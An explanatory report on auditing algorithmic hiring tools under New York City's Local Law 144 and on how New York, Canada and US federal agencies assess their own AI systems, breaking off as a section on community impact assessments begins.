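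A good ratio doesn't prove that a tool is fair, either. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) point out that equal selection rates don't measure how accurately a tool judges qualifications. For example, a tool that picked applicants at random would usually have ratios close to 1 in a large sample. A tool can also disadvantage one ethnic group through a related characteristic, such as the languages applicants speak. Testing the tool on pairs of otherwise identical CVs could reveal this, but the law doesn't require it.

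### Finding 116 audits

The city had no public collection of the audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them between July 2023 and November 2024. They searched employers' careers pages, job adverts and privacy policies, as well as auditors' websites, and compared their list with those of other researchers. When they found one audit on an auditor's site, they often found several more there.

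The researchers ended up with 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of a tool and a job as a separate audit. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software ranks or scores people, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke the law.

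Audits also disappeared, sometimes because an employer posted the new year's audit at the same web address and overwrote the old one. One report vanished before the researchers had saved it properly, and they had to leave it out. They found 25 reports for 2023 but could match only 13 to a report for 2024. The other employers may have skipped a year, stopped using the tool or put the new report somewhere else. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that a city agency collect every audit on one public page and that employers keep the old ones online.

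Many reports lacked basic information. For 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer started using the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it. They also couldn't tell which jobs the tool was for in 62% of the audits, but the law doesn't require employers to disclose that.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

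An earlier study, which searched employers' websites soon after the law took effect, found that 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because this one counts ratios and the later one counts audits, which makes this one sound far more reassuring. A full audit can contain more than 20 ratios because it covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and all their combinations. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being low, the chance of at least one low ratio would be about 56%.

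Some auditors also disagreed about how to apply the formula. Since every group is compared with the most successful one, no impact ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors usually differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose 50% of white applicants, 41% of Black applicants and 3 of 4 Pacific Islander applicants advance. An auditor who considers four people too few for a comparison will use the white rate and report a ratio of 0.82 for Black applicants. An auditor who uses the Pacific Islander rate will report 0.55. Using the white rate makes more sense statistically, but using the Pacific Islander rate is closer to the law's definition.

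### What the ratios leave out

The most common gap was missing demographic data. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, often because applicants can choose not to give it. Several audits had more applicants with missing data than without. The auditor has to report the number of applicants with missing data but leaves them out of the ratios.

In the earlier example, suppose another 20 people apply without stating their sex and the tool rejects them all. The published ratio stays at 0.8, but the true one depends on who they were:

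| The 20 rejected applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50 | 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50 | 40 ÷ 120 = 0.33 | 0.67 |
| All men | 50 ÷ 120 = 0.42 | 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Ten women and ten men | 50 ÷ 110 = 0.45 | 40 ÷ 110 = 0.36 | 0.80 |

Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the real audits. For each group, they assumed that all applicants with unknown details belonged to it, then calculated the group's ratio if the tool had rejected all of those applicants and if it had selected all of them. They held the other groups' rates constant. On the worst assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though the researchers acknowledge that such an extreme split is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the applicants with unknown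 details had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

The higher figure measures how little the audits rule out, not how many tools are biased. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing the selection rate for people whose race or sex is unknown. In the example, readers would learn that none of these 20 applicants advanced, compared with 45% of the others. The city's rules don't let auditors guess the missing details, for instance with software.

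Pooled data can hide a problem at a particular employer. The law lets several employers that use the same tool combine their records in one audit, even if they hire for different jobs. Suppose one employer receives applications from 400 men and 400 women, and half of each group advances. At a smaller employer, 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.5. In the combined data, 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women advance, and both employers can publish the resulting ratio of 0.9.

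An employer can normally rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed some of its own records, but the rules set no minimum share. An employer using the tool for the first time doesn't have to contribute any. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue with apparently identical results. Pooling may explain this, but the reports didn't make the reason clear.

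When an employer has too few records, the auditor can use "test data", meaning any data other than records of the tool's actual use on applicants or employees. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used real records, and 9% didn't make the source clear. The department's only requirement for test data is that the summary describe it and explain its use. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants scores from a random-number function. In other cases, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Neither result is much evidence of how the tool treats real applicants.

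Another problem is that the law compares how often each group scores above the median, but few employers would interview everyone above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and 4 women, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities at every possible cut-off, which would let employers look up the one they use.

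Vendors and auditors didn't always mention these limits. One dashboard marked every result green for "clear" although the audit relied entirely on test data. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were not influenced by biases, but the public version left out how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A job applicant could easily take such statements as a guarantee, which makes them close to audit washing even when every calculation follows the law.

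Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation that had already argued for stronger audits. The team has published its data and code, so others can check the figures. The sample includes only audits that employers chose to publish and the researchers found, so it can't show how biased hiring tools are in general.

### Null compliance: when an employer publishes nothing

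Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched employers' websites, as a job seeker would, for the audit reports and notices that the law requires. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices among 267 employers, or about 5% and 4%. Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the study gives 13 distinct reports and 13 notices. Employers put these documents in different parts of their websites, so applicants would have had trouble finding them.

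The roughly 95% of these employers that published no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer may have published nothing because it doesn't use such a tool, because it uses one in a way the law doesn't cover, or because it is ignoring a duty to publish. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell which explanation applies, and so can't tell whether the employer has complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance."

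Employers have used the leeway in the definition. In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, a lawyer describes several clients who set audits aside after the city published its final rules in April 2023, reasoning that their staff were involved enough in decisions for the law not to apply. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes Jacob Metcalf, who worked on the search of employers' websites, as saying that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the law covers them. An earlier draft of the rules would have covered most of these tools.

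Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools instead, even though the city had not brought any enforcement actions. Whether this helps applicants depends on what replaces the tools, since recruiters can be biased too, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason not to publish it. According to Consumer Reports, Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were posting favourable audits and withholding others, because other research suggested that many hiring tools fall short of the four-fifths rule. A company's lawyers might advise that breaking the audit law was less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. At the maximum fine DLA Piper gives, $1,500 per violation per day, a single violation could cost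 $547,500 over a year, but only if the city finds the violation and imposes the fine.

Selective publication is plausible but hard to prove from published audits. Gerchick and colleagues later found a low ratio in about half of these audits, so employers don't hide every unfavourable figure, but the finding doesn't show how many audits they hid.

Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they start using a tool. This would make it easier to catch employers who accept that the law covers them but forget or skip the audit. Employers who consider themselves exempt would still have no reason to register. The city could close that gap by requiring them to state briefly which tool they use and why they believe the law doesn't apply, though many more employers would then have to file paperwork.

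### What auditors say about the work

The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed for their study of the law had serious trouble getting the data they thought they needed. They also worried that the rules were loose enough for a dishonest company to choose flattering data or to obey the wording while defeating the purpose. Gerchick and colleagues found that published audits rarely describe how much access the auditor had. Readers therefore usually can't tell whether the auditor examined the tool itself or received a spreadsheet from the client.

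The firm BABL AI produced about 16% of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Khoa Lam and others at the firm distinguish between an auditor who tests a system directly and one who checks evidence of the client's own tests. They designed their criteria for the New York law around the second method. It is quicker when the client already has its own audit team, and they argue that it also makes the auditor more independent, because nobody can judge their own testing impartially.

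That argument has some merit, but the method makes the auditor depend more on what the client provides. Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. The department describes calculating impact ratios as part of the independent auditor's evaluation, so auditors also have to judge how much of the work they can leave to the client.

Lam and colleagues note that AI audits have no standard procedures, so auditors have to devise their own and quality may vary. An auditor who wrongly assures the public that a tool complies could also be held liable. Lam and colleagues want auditors to judge compliance against publicly available criteria and to publish at least the main results. This is stricter than publishing only a table of ratios, but a finding that the client complied with Local Law 144 still wouldn't mean that its tool was unbiased.

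Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas, a company that sells software for these audits. They complain that the law lets auditors use data from any place and any period. They suspect that some published audits used no New York data, because of the racial make-up of the applicants. They want audits to use only hiring records from the past 12 months that are relevant to the city. That would make the results more up to date and easier to compare, but small employers would more often have too little data and might have to use pooled records or test data instead.

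Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also object to a rule that lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the people in the data. In the 2020 census, Native American and Pacific Islander residents each made up well under 1% of the city's population. Women of two or more races made up 1.83% and men 1.57%, so an auditor whose applicants matched the population could omit both. They would abolish the rule. But a ratio based on four applicants can change a lot with a single decision, so publishing it without a warning could mislead readers. An auditor could publish how many people applied and how many advanced instead of the ratio.

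A related complaint is that the law covers only one step in hiring. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that in their own audits, decisions made before and after the model runs have considerably changed the outcome. The required figures don't show who gets the job, which is what applicants care about most.

The two suggest that regulators address dishonest clients by fully examining a small random sample of audited systems, running each tool together with its developers and auditors. A client that had supplied false records would then risk discovery. Eticas would probably gain business from stricter audit rules, but this proposal would also expose auditors' work, including its own, to inspection.

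### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, summarizes them in detail. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits under the law and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

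The department mostly waited for complaints. It received only two about these tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's number for information and complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the test calls weren't recorded as complaints about hiring tools, and the department's website gave no clear instructions for making such a complaint.

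Even a working hotline might have produced few complaints, because the department asks people to give the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. Applicants have the strongest grounds for complaint when an employer secretly uses a ranking tool, but they are then unlikely to know any of these details.

The department carried out one review of its own, of 32 companies that had published audits. It relied on publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union to find these companies, and it identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication.

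Nobody had yet fully investigated these 17 potential violations, and one company may account for more than one, so the count doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The comparison is still damaging for the department because both teams looked at the same companies. The Comptroller found that the department hadn't used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had the technical expertise.

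The review also started with the easiest cases, since all 32 companies had published something the department could compare with the rules. It left out employers that had published nothing, so it couldn't show whether they were exempt. The Comptroller's staff looked for such employers in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, and criticised the department for not pursuing such leads.

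The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak, because the department received two complaints through a faulty system and seldom looked for violations, so it would have little evidence either way. The second is more reasonable, because finding out whether one employer gives a score more weight than a recruiter's opinion could take interviews, records and a demonstration of the software.

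The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better staff training and records, more help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers repeat their audits every year. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. But it declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it said it might look at some. The changes it accepted should improve its handling of known cases, but they do little about employers that disclose nothing.

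Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that Levine has taken a more aggressive approach to enforcement. It also advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, but it concentrates on pricing, subscriptions and fees, so it is better evidence of a more active department than of a new campaign to enforce Local Law 144. In the autumn Levine also set out a strategy for AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

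The city council has also returned to the subject with *Local Law 25 of 2026* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. A separate bill, which Hoodline reported in May, would create an office to run an online complaint portal, inform the public and recommend enforcement. The portal would make complaining easier for applicants who know that a tool has assessed them. To reach those who don't know, the department would have to ask employers that have published nothing how they use their software. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, so an employer could find it hard to refuse.

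## Government agencies assessing their own systems

New York City makes employers hire an outside auditor for their hiring tools, while its own agencies must report which tools they use but can largely choose whether to assess the risks. Some of these tools help decide which child abuse investigations get an additional review. Canada and the US federal government require agencies to assess certain systems. Assessments in all three places are mostly first-party, meaning that the agency that wants to use a tool also describes it, classifies it and judges its risks.

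### New York City's list of tools

Since 2020, New York City has had to publish a yearly list of the "algorithmic tools" its agencies use. Under the criteria in NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a tool is listed only if it uses AI or a similar method of data analysis and makes or assists decisions that materially affect the public.

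For 2025, 58 agencies took part and 19 of them reported 86 tools, up from 55 the year before. The other 39, including the Department of Buildings and the Housing Authority, reported none. At a council hearing transcribed by citymeetings.nyc (2024), the city official Alex Foard said agencies had complied 100% with the reporting law in all four years. But an agency that left half its tools off its form would presumably still count as compliant.

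Even a detailed entry can leave questions open. The Administration for Children's Services handles about 50,000 investigations a year, and a quality assurance team has time to review about 3,000 of them. A model picks the cases by estimating which children are most likely to suffer confirmed physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. The entry says that investigators never see the scores, and that the agency trained the model on about 815,000 records and tested it on another 205,000. It doesn't give the test results, so a reader can't tell how often the model misses a child in danger, or whether it picks out families from some neighbourhoods more than others.

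City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) describes a risk tool at the same agency that uses neighbourhood and family size, which correlate with income. The 2025 entry mentions only a family's past and present involvement with child welfare services. The article doesn't name the tool, so it may be describing a different one or an older version.

An AI inventory can include tools that don't work reliably. New York City's lists the MyCity chatbot, which used ChatGPT, with a first reported use in 2023, according to City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information, and the city later abandoned it. The office responsible for MyCity also compiles the inventory and is developing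 the city's process for assessing AI risks.

### What the State Comptroller found in the city

The State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, first audited the city's use of AI in 2023. His office found that agencies had to report some tools but had no rules or guidance on how to use them. It recommended adopting a unified framework for AI, identifying gaps in policy, and writing policies to fill them. In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, it rated all three recommendations "partially implemented", according to Smart Cities Dive.

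City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and started work on risk assessments. But the assessments were "consultative or voluntary", and the city still relied on agencies to report their own tools. It had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

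The Office of Technology and Innovation replied that it was reviewing the recommendations and that its latest report documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but it doesn't answer the main criticism. The count can rise because agencies report more carefully or because they use more AI, and in either case it doesn't show how many tools are missing from the report.

The city council had already tried to fix some of this in November 2025, when it passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act. The bills create an office to audit agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints, set mandatory standards for fairness testing and independent evaluation, and require a public list of the systems the office has assessed before deployment (New York City Council, 2025). Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaigning group, objected that the bills didn't set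 specific audit criteria.

The office was due by June 2026. City Hall told City & State in July that the budget included six positions for it, but had announced nothing more by late August. Those six people would have to examine 86 known tools and any others that agencies want to introduce. The city also has a poor record of keeping such bodies going. A task force set up in 2018 took 18 months to produce a report, and the algorithms officer post it led to lasted only until 2022.

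### New York State and the missing face recognition system

DiNapoli's office found similar problems in state government. Its April 2025 audit covered four agencies, including the Department of Motor Vehicles and the prison service. GovTech's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* describes an eight-page state AI policy with two sentences on managing bias. The prison service used AI to monitor inmates' phone calls, but its contract with the supplier did nothing to reduce biases that might lead to unfair investigations. None of the four agencies had periodically reviewed its AI for accuracy or bias.

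The DMV had exempted its face recognition software from AI oversight, even though the state's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) had determined otherwise. DiNapoli complained that the policy left agencies to decide for themselves what counted as responsible use. According to Bay News 9 (2025), he planned to propose a bill requiring regular independent audits. ITS replied that the state's newly appointed chief AI officer was already building a stronger framework and providing more training.

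The state published its first inventory that December. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported anything, and they listed a total of 19 programs, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026). The DMV listed two tools, for verifying documents and translating forms, but omitted the face recognition system it has used since 2010, which the Comptroller had singled out eight months earlier. The State Police didn't appear, although contract records show they use Dataminr, an AI threat-monitoring service. Chatbots in at least seven county social services departments were also missing.

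Some of these omissions may be legitimate, because agencies can ask to keep a tool off the public list for privacy or safety reasons. The director of ITS told legislators in February that he guessed this was why the list was "smaller than it should be". The state doesn't publish the number of tools it withholds, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing tool was withheld or forgotten. According to a disclaimer on the inventory, ITS hasn't independently validated the entries.

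In June 2026 ITS changed its policy so that agencies assess the risks of their AI largely on their own. It dropped a provision that would have required some agencies, including the Labor Department, to carry out the assessments with ITS. The Labor Department matches job seekers with vacancies using Eightfold, a hiring platform that faces a lawsuit over its screening practices. The department told Zou that it had completed a risk assessment, but didn't say whether it was taking extra precautions because of the lawsuit.

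### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making leaves officials less room to decide how risky their own system is. Before a federal institution uses an automated decision system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with a scoring formula. Cen and Alur counted 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation in the version they described in 2024. The risk questions cover matters such as who the decision affects and how easily the institution could reverse it. The institution must publish the results.

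The score puts the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at the higher ones:

| Risk score, as a share of the maximum | Impact level | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | I | The system can | No special approval |
| 26% to 50% | II | The system can | No special approval |
| 51% to 75% | III | A person | The institution's deputy head |
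| 76% to 100% | IV | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for a small housing grant, and the department's answers give a risk score of 55%. That score is Level III, so a person has to make each final decision. But the formula takes 15% off the risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation. That would bring the score below 50%, and the software could then decide applications by itself.

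The formula is useful because anyone with the answers can recalculate the level and see which answers mattered, but the department writes those answers. When the score is near the boundary between two levels, the department can avoid a burdensome requirement by describing its safeguards generously, and a correct calculation doesn't prove that the safeguards exist. The directive also requires the department to test for unintended bias, and to review the assessment when the system changes. Cen and Alur list the penalties for non-compliance as "case-by-case", at the discretion of the Treasury Board's secretariat and possibly other oversight bodies.

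### What US federal agencies have to do

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The memorandum, also known as M-25-21, defines this as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal or significant effect on rights or safety. The US rules have no scoring formula, but OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, such as screening job applicants, detecting benefit fraud and identifying criminal suspects. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

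For high-impact AI, the agency has to:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If it can't get the code or data, it can query the system, or send test cases to the supplier and get the results back.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment. This covers the system's purpose and benefits, the quality of its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
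3. Monitor the system in use, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight.
4. Offer people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and a way for users and the public to give feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this or stop using the system. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The rules don't apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices.

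M-25-21 kept much of an earlier memorandum from the Biden administration, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that it omits the explicit requirement to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups.

### What happened after the April deadline

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their replies with their published inventories. The results varied widely:

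| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, and reported pausing or ending any that fell short |
| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
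| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for another |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact, both of them Microsoft Copilot products |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

Some of the reclassifications may be right, because a general office assistant such as Copilot is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassifying a tool also removes the duty to test and assess it, so an agency short of time has a reason to reclassify even if the change is unjustified.

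Later audits examined the documentation behind the inventories. The inspector general for tax administration looked at five uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Staff said they had checked the data, but four of the five uses had no testing documentation, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Managers agreed that better records would help and admitted that they hadn't made them a priority. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline, for the high-impact systems it was already using.

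The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic relief loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general has the better argument, since OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes both loans and fraud detection. The tool might have qualified for an exemption as a pilot, but the agency would still have had to certify and track it. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

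### Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has more than 50 high-impact AI uses at various stages, many of them in immigration enforcement. It published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and removed the safeguards it had previously listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

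The department also made improvements. It reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants were to go into hiding while their cases were pending. The deadline may have prompted the retirement, but the department didn't explain it.

Mobile Fortify, an ICE app that identifies people from photographs of their faces, shows that an agency can complete a form without revealing much about its system. ICE began using the app in May 2025. In January 2026 FedScoop reported that ICE hadn't finished the impact assessment or identified the app's potential effects. OMB's deadline hadn't passed, but the assessment could no longer influence the decision to launch. In the updated inventory, ICE stated that it had "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gave no results or error rates. It also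 stated that it doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the app's models, which belong to Customs and Border Protection.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in February that the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) January AI inventory contained the required information. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards. EconoTimes points out that GAO checked whether the department had supplied the required information, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether the public could judge the risks from it.

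### Why the problems recur

The most basic problem is that nobody can assess a tool that is missing from the inventory. Court-ordered disclosures and contract records have revealed some of these tools. Lawfare reports that, according to documents released through litigation, ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. EconoTimes cites an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) inspector general that found 66 uses excluded from public reporting without a formal justification. Inventories can also include tools that don't belong. GAO checked two cybersecurity entries in an earlier DHS inventory and found that one was not AI. An auditor could find many of the errors by comparing each inventory with the agency's contracts and software licences.

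Classification is another weak point because the person who decides whether a tool is high-impact often works for the agency that would have to pay for the assessment. Canada's formula limits that discretion, and OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each decision to overturn a presumption that a tool is high-impact. DHS has not done this consistently. It said it downgraded a database that uses face recognition to detect visa fraud because the database works as an advanced search function, but it gave no reason for downgrading the traveller identity tool.

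Agencies can also struggle to assess systems that come from suppliers. Mathur, a former White House adviser on AI, told Gizmodo that agencies can't understand a system's effects if they lack its code, data or algorithm. OMB's alternative, querying the system, would at least reveal error rates, and an agency can insist on access before it signs a contract. Commercial secrecy isn't the only obstacle, because the supplier may be another part of the same department, as with Mobile Fortify.

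Agencies also lack trained people. The Federation of American Scientists warns that small or poorly funded agencies, including those whose tools matter most to people on low incomes, may struggle to build the safeguards OMB now leaves to them. Veterans Affairs could complete the fields for 90 systems, while the Small Business Administration hadn't convened its AI governance board. Staffing doesn't explain every failure, however, since the IRS had data scientists who ran the checks but didn't write them down.

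Little happens to an agency that ignores the rules. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using a system that doesn't comply, but OMB relies on them to do so, and the memorandum creates no rights for the public. DHS published nothing about many of its safeguards between April and July, and outsiders don't know whether it switched off any of those systems during those months. New York's audits have a similar limitation. The Comptroller recommended improvements in 2023 and was still asking for them three years later.

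### The case for lighter assessment

Agencies reasonably complain that heavy assessment can delay useful services. New York City's 311 app, for instance, lets residents photograph a problem and suggests which service request fits. If the suggestion is wrong, the resident can presumably choose another. Months of review would be a greater burden than the mistakes. John Paul Farmer, formerly the city's chief technology officer, asked whether the new accountability office would work fast enough for agencies and let them experiment with low-risk tools.

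The federal personnel office made a broader version of this argument in August 2026. Its director, Scott Kupor, told agencies that avoiding AI in hiring may be harming the "efficiency and quality" of recruitment. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports the office's view that most uses of AI to evaluate applicants are not high-impact. The office argues that if an official independently reviews the evidence and reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review is the basis for the decision. The office's chief information officer said some agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

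Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaigning group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence a decision without formally making it. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and an AI tool recommends 30. An official reads those 30 applications and interviews ten of the applicants. The official used their own judgment to choose among the 30, but nobody has independently reviewed the other 370. On the personnel office's own reasoning, the tool should count as high-impact for those 370 applicants. An agency that looked only at the final interviews could easily miss this, much as employers in New York City can escape the audit law by giving a score slightly less weight.

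Anex-Ries and the personnel office both point out that a high-impact label doesn't ban a tool. Agencies can also reduce the burden of assessment by reusing an assessment for closely related systems, which OMB encourages, or by starting with a pilot. The pilot exemption needs firm limits. ICE began using a tool that captures and analyses licence plates in September 2025. By July 2026 it had relabelled the tool as a pilot and deleted the entries on its safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". OMB requires pilots to be limited in scale and duration, so agencies could publish each pilot's end date and the maximum number of people it will affect before it starts.

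## Public participation: three community pilots and a survey of developers

New York's State Comptroller found that New York City had no formal way for the public to raise concerns about its AI tools. Some organisations have tried asking people for their concerns before a system is in full use. In May 2023 Data & Society launched the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, or AIMLab, to work out how to do this. The lab ran pilot assessments with a city government, a non-profit and a company, and turned what it learned into a free toolkit. *Start Here*, the toolkit's opening guide, explains that the method "does not quantify the changes introduced by a system". Instead, staff ask the people most likely to be harmed by a system what could go wrong, which doesn't require a large technical team.

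### San José: cameras on city vehicles

In July 2023 San José's city council told staff to test whether AI could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city drove a vehicle with cameras through one district, and companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping. They also trained it to recognise tents and vehicles people were living in. Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?* reported that officials hoped this would help connect homeless people with services and housing.

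The city's digital privacy office worked with AIMLab to get community organisations' views on the pilot. Young and Kneese (2025) explain in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that the concerns came mainly from residents working for immigrant rights, while the city contacted groups representing homeless people. Many residents feared that the city would use the software to penalise people living in vehicles rather than help them. They wanted to know whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or support. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents, which were pushing more people to live in vehicles.

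A technical audit could have measured how often the software mistook an empty van for someone's home, but it couldn't have settled the residents' main concern, because an accurate detection can be used to tow a vehicle as easily as to send a social worker.

During the assessment, *The Guardian* ran a front-page story about the pilot, and a campaign group called it dystopian. The city then shifted its goals from encampments and lived-in vehicles to road safety, which residents had named as a priority in the assessment. Young and Kneese think the article did more than the assessment to make the city act. The timing supports them, but the assessment did give the city a better goal, and the city might have changed course without the article because it had always meant to consider residents' views before adopting the technology more widely.

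It is less clear how complete the change was. The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* describes a search for obstructions such as potholes, leaf piles and abandoned vehicles. The pilot's protocol forbids the city to use the data to identify individuals or investigate immigration status, but police may request stored footage. In September 2025 a local television report, Dorsey's *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions*, still listed lived-in vehicles among the targets. It didn't attribute this to a city official, so it may be a mistake. Whether lived-in vehicles are still a target matters more now, because in the pilot's second phase the software sends its detections to the city's service-request system without staff entering them by hand.

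The city has continued to consult residents. It prepared material in four languages for community meetings in February 2025. Arias, writing for the organisation US Ignite, reports that the city asked residents about the list of objects to detect.

### South Africa: a chatbot for survivors of violence

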